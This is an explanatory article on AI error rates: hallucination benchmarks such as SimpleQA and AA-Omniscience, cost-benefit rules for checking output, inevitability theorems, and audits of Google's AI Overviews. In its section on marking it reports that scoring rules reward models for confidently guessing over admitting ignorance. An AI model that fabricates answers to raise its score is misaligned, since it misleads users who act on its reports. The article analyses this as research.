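# Mistakes as grounds for scepticism about AI: error rates, public trust and adoption

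## What an error rate can and cannot tell a user

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text trained on a very large body of writing. People use these systems to look things up, draft letters, write software and summarise medical records. The output is often good, but it is sometimes wrong, and the errors are hard to notice because wrong output usually reads as well as correct output.

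When are an AI system's errors a reason to doubt it, or to refuse to use it? People often draw both conclusions together, though they are quite different. An error here means an output that is wrong by a stated marking method, and the error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong on a stated set of tasks.

One conclusion is that the system lacks the ability its good answers seem to display, because it makes mistakes that nobody who understood the subject would make.

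The other argument is that people should not use the system, because it makes mistakes and nobody can say in advance which answers will contain them.

A user's opinion of a system's ability can differ from their willingness to use it. A lawyer can think a model is brilliant at contract law and still refuse to let it file anything, while a writer might use a spelling checker every day despite thinking it understands nothing. To judge ability, a user needs to know what kinds of mistake the system makes and why. The decision to use it depends on the consequences, and an error rate is only one of the quantities needed to work those out.

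### How a fluent falsehood comes about

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example from November 2025, when they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as a common meaning, Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

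The cause lies partly in how a model learns. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labelled true or false. Spelling and grammar follow regular patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely gets them wrong, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday in the same way because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the task to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no quantity of pictures will teach it to identify each animal's date of birth.

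A model asked for a birthday it has not learned will still produce a date, in the right format and in a well-formed sentence. It has learned the form of such answers thoroughly, but the content is close to a guess, so fluency is poor evidence of truth. Cook (2025) makes the same point in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, noting that a model that gets the capital of Illinois wrong might say Chicago but would not say Seattle. Later training removes many of these falsehoods, though common tests still reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

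Hallucinations are only one kind of error. Omissions are another. A summary that leaves out a symptom, even if everything in it is true, may do more harm than one that contains a false statement.

### Five things the percentage leaves out

The most basic thing missing from an error rate is the set of tasks it was measured on. In research on medical summaries alone, published hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. This range mostly reflects differences in what researchers asked for and how they marked it. Performance can also vary by task within a single test, and an average hides this. *The Checking Problem* (2026) compares models on the office work of regulated firms. Two models with freely downloadable weights scored 0.927 and 0.954 across all the tasks, but 0.319 and 0.917 on reconciliation, which involves finding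 out whether a statement's figures agree and by how much they differ. The overall scores would have been almost no help to a firm choosing a tool for reconciliation.

Severity is the size of the harm that follows if someone acts on an error. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term chatbot users, described asking how to sterilise lab specimens and being told to put ethanol on live frogs, which would have killed them. That advice and a wrong publication date each add one to a count of errors.

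Two systems with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 questions to 21 downloadable models and graded each answer on a nine-grade scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions, a high figure because the set includes traps. On Wang's fitted curves, each further point of severity made DeepSeek's errors about 4.5 times rarer and Ministral's about 13 times rarer, so DeepSeek's errors were much more likely to be severe. The finding that equal error rates can conceal unequal harm is more secure than the exact ranking of models, which largely failed to hold when Wang merged the nine grades into five. Frequent errors can also be minor. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of those using AI note-takers found errors in 10–30% of the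 documentation, yet about half called the errors insignificant or minor.

Detectability, the chance that a user notices an error before acting on it, also matters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Expertise also affects detection. The computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly caught hallucinations about coding and other technical topics, which they already knew. But people tend to consult chatbots about things they do not know, where they may be less likely to notice errors.

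Even experts miss many errors in AI output. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. This was a small simulation, and no real patients were waiting for replies. In a larger test, reported in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

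Checking also takes time, money or attention. A generated picture can be checked at a glance, but a clinical note takes much longer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the research team, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when physicians change less than 30% of the text. The team has not yet timed the editing. Checking takes less effort if the system gives a usable confidence score, because a reviewer can then start with the least certain outputs. *The Checking Problem* observes that without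 such a score, the reviewer has nothing to sort by.

The last consideration is the baseline, meaning whatever the user would otherwise rely on, whether a person, a search engine, or nothing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. It also found that physicians had left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes they had written themselves for the same patients.

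A comparison with a baseline can still depend on the measure. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, by Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), senior physicians judged ward-round records for 256 poisoning cases without knowing who or what had written them. DeepSeek's records scored slightly higher for overall quality than the hospital physicians' own, 24.14 against 23.86 out of 25, but contained nearly twice as many errors, 2.56 per record against 1.38. Most of the gap came from omissions; fabrications were about equally common in both. Records with the potential for permanent harm were rare from every source, but DeepSeek produced eight, GPT-5.1 five and the physicians two. Users could reasonably choose differently depending on whether they care more about the average record or the worst one.

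### When using the system pays

These quantities fit into a simple rule. Let V be the value of a correct answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let e be the error rate on the user's own tasks, d the share of errors that checking catches, and c the cost of one check. Assume that a user who catches an error throws the answer away, gaining and losing nothing. Then, per answer:

- unchecked use is worth (1 − e)V − eL
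- checked use is worth (1 − e)V − e(1 − d)L − c

Unchecked use beats doing nothing when the error rate e is below the break-even rate, V/(V + L). Checking beats not checking when the average loss it prevents, edL, is greater than c, the burden of checking. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version of this condition for chains of AI agents that pass work along. The checks it models catch only errors inherited from an earlier step, so even a perfect check achieves little where most errors arise in the current step.

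Kalai and colleagues apply the same algebra to a model's decision whether to answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75%, so the break-even error rate is 25%.

To illustrate the rule, suppose that V = 10, L = 190, d = 0.8 and c = 5. The break-even error rate for unchecked use is then 10/200, or 5%.

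| | Error rate 10% | Error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of unchecked use | −10 | 6.0 |
| Value of checked use | 0.2 | 4.04 |
| Better choice | check | do not check |
| Errors acted on under that choice | 2% | 2% |

At an error rate of 10%, checking turns a heavy loss into a tiny gain and leaves a residual error (the errors the user still acts on after any checking) of 2%. With a better model whose error rate is 2%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so a sensible user stops and acts on every error the model makes. The user is better off by almost 6 units per answer, but the residual error is still 2%, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors.

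Different numbers would produce the same effect, though not necessarily an exact tie. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate drops below about 3.3%. If the rate fell from 3.4% to 3.2%, the user would stop checking, and the share of errors acted on would rise from about 0.7% to 3.2%, though the user would still be slightly better off. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, makes a similar prediction for workers who can vary how long they check. If each extra minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, a worker stops when the errors left are no longer worth another minute, and that point is the same however many errors there were at the start. Better models then save time but let about as many errors through. This prediction has yet to be measured, but it means that a user who still runs into as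 many mistakes as last year can't conclude from that alone that the model failed to improve.

The result is also sensitive to d. In *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to a d of about 0.88. The experts in *EduPanel* achieved only 0.44. With a d of 0.44 and an error rate of 10%, checked use in the example is worth −6.64 per answer. That user is right to refuse the system, even though a colleague who catches more errors could gain slightly from using it.

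Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the approach of Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor withholds treatment when disease is improbable, treats when it is probable enough, and orders a test only in between. It also reports that the calculated threshold for treating tuberculosis is a 2–3% probability of disease, while most physicians say they would wait for 20–50%. One explanation is that physicians count harm they cause as worse than harm they fail to prevent. A user who would feel worse about a chatbot's mistake than about their own is in effect using a larger L.

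Everything so far compares the system with doing nothing. If a person could answer instead, the acceptable error rate may be lower. In the same example, a person who errs 3% of the time and costs 2 units per answer has a net value of 2 units per answer, so unchecked AI has to err less than 4% of the time to do better. If that person cost 6 units per answer, their net value would be negative, and the original 5% limit would apply again.

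These calculations assume that users know e, but they seldom know it for their own tasks and must act on an estimate. In the example system, underestimating e is much worse than overestimating it. A user who believes the error rate is 2% when it is 10% skips the check and loses 10.2 units per answer compared with checking. A user who believes it is 10% when it is 2% checks needlessly and loses 1.96 units per answer compared with not checking. *Counting the Bandages* accordingly advises people who must misjudge a model to do so "in the paranoid direction".

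## Tests of factual recall across model generations

Few users can measure the error rate on their own tasks, so most estimates start from a published test. The simplest tests ask a model short factual questions without a search engine or any documents, so it has to answer from memory. Because each question has one short answer, a second model can do the marking, and testers can put thousands of questions to every new release. This has produced many results on recall, but they are easy to misread because testers have kept changing the questions and the marking, and don't all define "hallucination rate" the same way.

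### SimpleQA and PersonQA

In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The company deliberately chose questions that its own models tended to get wrong. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got about 38% right, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got about 43%. Other testers adopted the questions, and some later used them to test Google's AI search answers.

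PersonQA is an internal OpenAI set of factual questions about public figures. It became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to their system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a release), o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Many commentators concluded that hallucination was getting worse as models became more capable.

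The system card also reports accuracy, which was 59% for o3 and 47% for o1. If the accuracy and error figures are both shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 left about 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only about 8%. For every hundred questions, then, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying that o3 made more claims overall and so made more accurate and more inaccurate ones. That explanation does not fit o4-mini, a much smaller model, which got only 36% of the questions right, fewer than o1, though it answered about 84% of them.

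The result gave users who wanted reliable factual answers a reason to prefer o1 to o3, but it was weak evidence that the newer model knew less.

### Three measures of the same answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that reports knowledge and guessing separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python data libraries, in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The company published 600 of them and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

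The company derives three measures from each model's responses:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, a total that includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer.
- The net score, which the company first called the Omniscience Index, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

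People misread the second measure. Its denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly, so it measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a wrong one anyway. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Under that description, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The model failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of the whole test.

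No model did well when the test came out in November 2025. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reports that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, because it guessed less, although its accuracy works out at only about 36%. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Within days, Gemini 3 Pro became the fourth of 40 models to do so, with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

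The table shows results for some of the leading models on the original question set. Where Artificial Analysis gives only two of the measures, the third is calculated, as are the shares of questions answered wrongly. "Neither" combines partial answers and refusals. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Results from | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
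|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sept 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 44 |

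In ten months the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67%, and the leading models' wrong answers fell from 39–49% of all questions to 19–24%. A reader who followed only the hallucination rate could easily have missed this large improvement. Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 73%, between those of Grok 4 and GPT-5, although it gave far fewer wrong answers than either.

Google reached its score mostly by reducing guessing. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy hardly changed. About 18% of questions went from a wrong answer to no answer. OpenAI improved on both measures. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy 4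 points higher. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 38% of the test to 19%.

In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's newer models answered more often when unsure. In July, Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy over Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With Opus 5's accuracy at about 60%, that rise amounts to something like 3 more wrong answers per hundred questions, against 7 more right ones. Fable 5.1 gave slightly under 2 more correct answers per hundred than Fable 5 and about the same number of additional wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the two effects cancel out in the net score. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 also gave more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5, and its net result was slightly lower.

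### How one model can rank first and near the bottom

On the newest version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy but gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it fails to get right. Its accuracy is 68% and its net score is 46. The difference, 22%, is the share of all questions that it answered wrongly. That is about 69% of the 32% it did not get right, and this proportion is its hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, ranks its predecessor, Fable 5, first on accuracy and fifteenth on avoiding hallucination.

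Google's Gemini 4 Argon is at the other end, with the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. It is not among the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 46. At a 4% hallucination rate, Argon would need an accuracy of about 48% to score 46, so its accuracy can be no higher than that. It answered between 2% and 4% of the questions incorrectly and left at least half without a full answer.

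Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, has the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Each of these models is best on a different measure, so the choice of model depends on which measure the reader uses.

A low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model is good. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than frontier models. A small model knows relatively little, but it can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it does not know the answer to.

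The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 5 of the 10 questions in every hundred that it now leaves without a full answer, it would be right on 73% and still wrong on 22%. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it did not get right. The change would also lower the model's standing in the company's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the general Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the model would gain 0.5 points on the first and lose about 0.6 on the second. For most purposes, the share of all questions answered wrongly is the better figure to follow, alongside the share answered correctly.

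Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on accuracy in AA-Omniscience v1.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model can rank high on accuracy while guessing a great deal, as Fable 5.1 did, so the ranking alone does not show whether either company's models now give fewer wrong answers.

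### When the test changes and the model does not

Testers replace a benchmark once it reaches saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests intended to last for years now reach saturation within months. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its general index when it retired three saturated tests. It dropped a fourth, the science test GPQA Diamond, on 4 September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

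Published scores shift when the tests behind them are replaced. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 1 September but 53 by 9 September, because the company had added harder tests in between. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has a score of 65 on Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Anyone who compared the 66 with the 65 would think Anthropic had made no progress in two months, although the newer model was scored on a much harder set of tasks.

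Artificial Analysis also revised its AA-Omniscience benchmark in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns that this reflects the change of questions.

An invented example shows how the drop happens. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,200 wrong and declines 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score 40 and its hallucination rate 50%. If 2,000 easy questions that it answered correctly are then removed, accuracy falls to 40% and the net score to 10, though the model has not changed. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because it is calculated only from questions the model did not answer correctly. Removing easy questions therefore lowers accuracy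 and the net score much more than the hallucination rate, although adding new questions can change all three. The revisions raised Fable 5.1's net score from 43 to 46.

The revision also gave some evidence on whether developers had trained their models on the answers. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. Since the company released the public questions only with the new version, this shows that the two sets are equally hard, but not how the scores will compare after developers have had the public questions for a year.

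Changes in marking are harder to notice. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55%. By September, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 43 and 63.6%. The most likely reason is an August update to the grading, which Artificial Analysis (2026) expected to raise scores slightly. The launch figures imply that Fable 5 got about 61% of answers right and 21% wrong, and the September figures imply 65% and 22%. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but the hallucination rate rose by nearly 9 points because the marker accepted more answers as correct. Marking may also account for some of the rise in accuracy since 2025, perhaps 4 points.

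The best-known case outside recall is the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells AI search software. It measures how often a model adds claims to a summary that the source document does not support. For the first two years, Vectara used about a thousand mostly short documents, and the best models reached rates of around 1%. In November 2025 it switched to about 7,700 longer documents from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had rates above 10%. Joining the two series in one chart would give the false impression that models had become ten times more error-prone.

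Two models can be compared if they took the same version of a test and had the same marker. Two generations of models can also be compared if the tester has run the old ones again on the new questions. A gap between models is safer evidence than a single score. Percentages from different tests can't be compared at all. o3's 33% on PersonQA is a share of all questions, while GPT-5's 81% on AA-Omniscience is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, so comparing them would mislead even if the questions had been identical. None of these rates is an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user, because testers choose difficult questions and don't let the model look anything up.

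A smaller complication is that results charted under one model's name may include answers from another. Anthropic sends some Fable 5 requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when they trigger its safety filters. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its index, including some AA-Omniscience questions.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

A model that has never learned a person's birthday will still produce a date, as the previous section described. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, published in September 2025, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang derive a mathematical bound on such errors. They show that a model would make errors after its first stage of training even if the training text contained none. Their analysis does not depend on the details of how today's models work, and they also apply it to models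 that reason or search.

The main idea is to link generating text to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. V is the set of plausible valid outputs, including "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible errors. In a test of this simpler task, half the items come from the valid training text and half come at random from E, and a classifier must label each item as valid or an error. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid?"), and err is the probability that the language model generates an error.

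Any language model can be used to classify items as valid or invalid. An item is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. This classifier can fail in two ways, and both affect generation.

- It can label an error as valid. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model must generate those errors at least a tenth of the time.
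- It can label a valid statement as an error. Then the model gives too little probability to something that does occur in the training text. If the model is well calibrated, the total probability it gives to such unlikely-looking outputs is still about right, so the probability missing from the valid statement has gone to other unlikely outputs. Valid outputs can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it, and errors take the rest.

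Adding the two cases gives the bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half the test. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from calibration at that one threshold. For many factual questions |V|/|E| is tiny, because a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. If no classifier built from the model can label more than 90% of items correctly, the model will generate errors roughly 20% of the time, less the two small terms.

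For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a classifier can rely only on having seen the fact. To estimate err_iiv for such facts, Kalai and his co-authors use an old statistical result of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text therefore indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It will do much better on Einstein's birthday, which appears very often.

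Among models whose weights are public, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises with model size, which is consistent with larger models having more room for rare facts. But when the test launched, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2, mainly because it guessed less.

### Marking that rewards a guess

The bound concerns the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, and could in principle teach it to decline when it does not know. The second half of the OpenAI paper tries to explain why they had not done so more thoroughly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Under that rule, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing never lowers the model's expected score, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten influential tests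 that Kalai and his co-authors reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who wants a high leaderboard ranking will therefore prefer a model that guesses when it is unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. Testers would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct one earns one point and "I don't know" scores zero. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is only 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, by answering, so it should decline. This reverses the break-even rule from the previous section, because the tester picks the threshold and calculates the penalty from it.

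Some school examinations have used negative marking for decades. Kalai and his co-authors want the main tests to adopt it, since a separate hallucination test will have little influence if twenty others reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is a step towards this. Its net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is the penalty for t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, a lenient standard for a doctor or a lawyer.

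### What the inevitability theorems prove

The mathematical results often cited to show that language models will always hallucinate are sound, but they prove less than their titles suggest.

Two years before the OpenAI paper, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It covers a model that generates statements without being given a question. If the model is calibrated and the facts have no pattern, it will generate statements outside its training distribution at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear once in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this framework defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, with no further notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia,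 whether or not those statements are true. *Innovation* also counts a model as hallucinating if it gives any positive probability to such a statement.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a different kind of proof. It takes a list of all possible language models and a list of possible questions, then constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, so no computable model can answer every question correctly under every possible set of correct answers. The proof does not set a minimum error rate for questions people actually ask, and it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Suzuki and colleagues argued in 2025 that these inevitable hallucinations can still be so rare that they make no practical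 difference.

The OpenAI paper rejects the strong conclusion that language models must hallucinate. Its counterexample is a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to anything else and so never hallucinates. The program escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated in the technical sense. It declines to answer far more often than the people who wrote the training text did, which makes δ large. The theorems therefore do not prevent a developer from making wrong answers rare. A model that faithfully imitates the distribution of its training text will generate some falsehoods, but a model can instead depart from that distribution and withhold answers.

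### The price in answers withheld

Gemini 4 Argon is good evidence that developers can get a large general model to abstain rather than guess. It gives wrong answers to at most 4% of questions that testers chose for their difficulty, but leaves at least half of them without a full answer. Abstaining loses only the correct answers that the model would have given by guessing, because a wrong guess would not have helped the user.

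OpenAI's own figures suggest that a model can decline many more questions and lose very few correct answers. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 99% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini, a model of a similar class, declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Per hundred questions, it gave 2 fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. The trade-off was much less favourable between o1 and o3. o3 attempted more questions than o1, and about 41% of the extra attempts were right, so a user who had stayed with o1 would have lost 12 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided 17 wrong ones. Both comparisons give only rough estimates of the effect of guessing less, because the models also differ in other ways.

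Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 come close to competing for the same buyer. The table shows both models' scores under three penalties, calculated from their results on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong (%) | 5 | 22 |
| Neither (%) | 37 | 10 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 45 | 2 |
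| Score with a penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) | 18 | −130 |

Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice for unchecked use only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. That may be true of a pub quiz or a brainstorm, but not of most reference work, and Carbon's advantage becomes very large as the penalty for wrong answers grows. The comparison slightly disadvantages Fable 5.1, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had stated a penalty of 9.

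Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection after the OpenAI paper came out, arguing that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Carbon's 37% is higher, but people ask chatbots far easier questions than these, so they should see a much lower refusal rate.

Search also reduces the disadvantage of declining to answer from memory, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer in a few seconds. Jackson, Keating and colleagues therefore recommend models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, for systems that pass hard questions to external tools. A model that guesses confidently suits such a system less well, since it may never start the search.

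## Errors in AI answers to search and news questions

Recall tests measure what a model can answer without web access, but many everyday questions now go to AI systems that search before they answer. Searching can supply facts the model never learned, but it also adds new sources of error, because the system can choose a bad page, misread a good one, or cite a link that does not support its answer. Researchers have audited both Google's search summaries and chatbots' answers about the news more than once, which gives some evidence on whether these errors are becoming rarer.

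### Google's summaries and the glue on the pizza

AI Overviews are short answers that Google places above its search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages and adds links to its sources. Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and people soon shared its mistakes. One overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Digital Trends traced this advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another overview used a satirical article to answer the question of how many rocks a person should eat.

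Google explained the errors shortly afterwards in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. It called the rocks question a "data void", a subject on which the web has little serious content. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and one of the few pages that addressed it was a joke. Google also said many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It made more than a dozen technical changes, such as detecting nonsensical queries better, using less satire and forum content, and restricting when an overview appears.

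The glue answer exposed a weakness, since a system that presents a joke as advice may also fail in less obvious cases. But it was very poor evidence of how often overviews were wrong, because people were hunting for absurd answers and shared the ones they found. Fortune (2024) later described how news coverage of the glue answer was feeding the same wrong result, though its own reporters got no overview when they searched for pizza, cheese and glue. Neither finding is good evidence of how accurate overviews were on other questions, because both concern a single notorious one.

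Google's post contains no error rate either. Google reported finding content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million queries with an overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so a wrong date would not count. It also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figure for either. Featured snippets are an older feature that displays a passage from a web page above the results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Featured snippets linked to commercial sites more often than overviews did, so claiming to match them was modest, at least as far as sources go.

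### What Oumi measured

The first widely reported error rate came from Oumi, a startup that builds AI models to check claims. The New York Times asked Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews and published the results in April 2026. The Miami Herald also ran the article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi put the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test to AI Overviews in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

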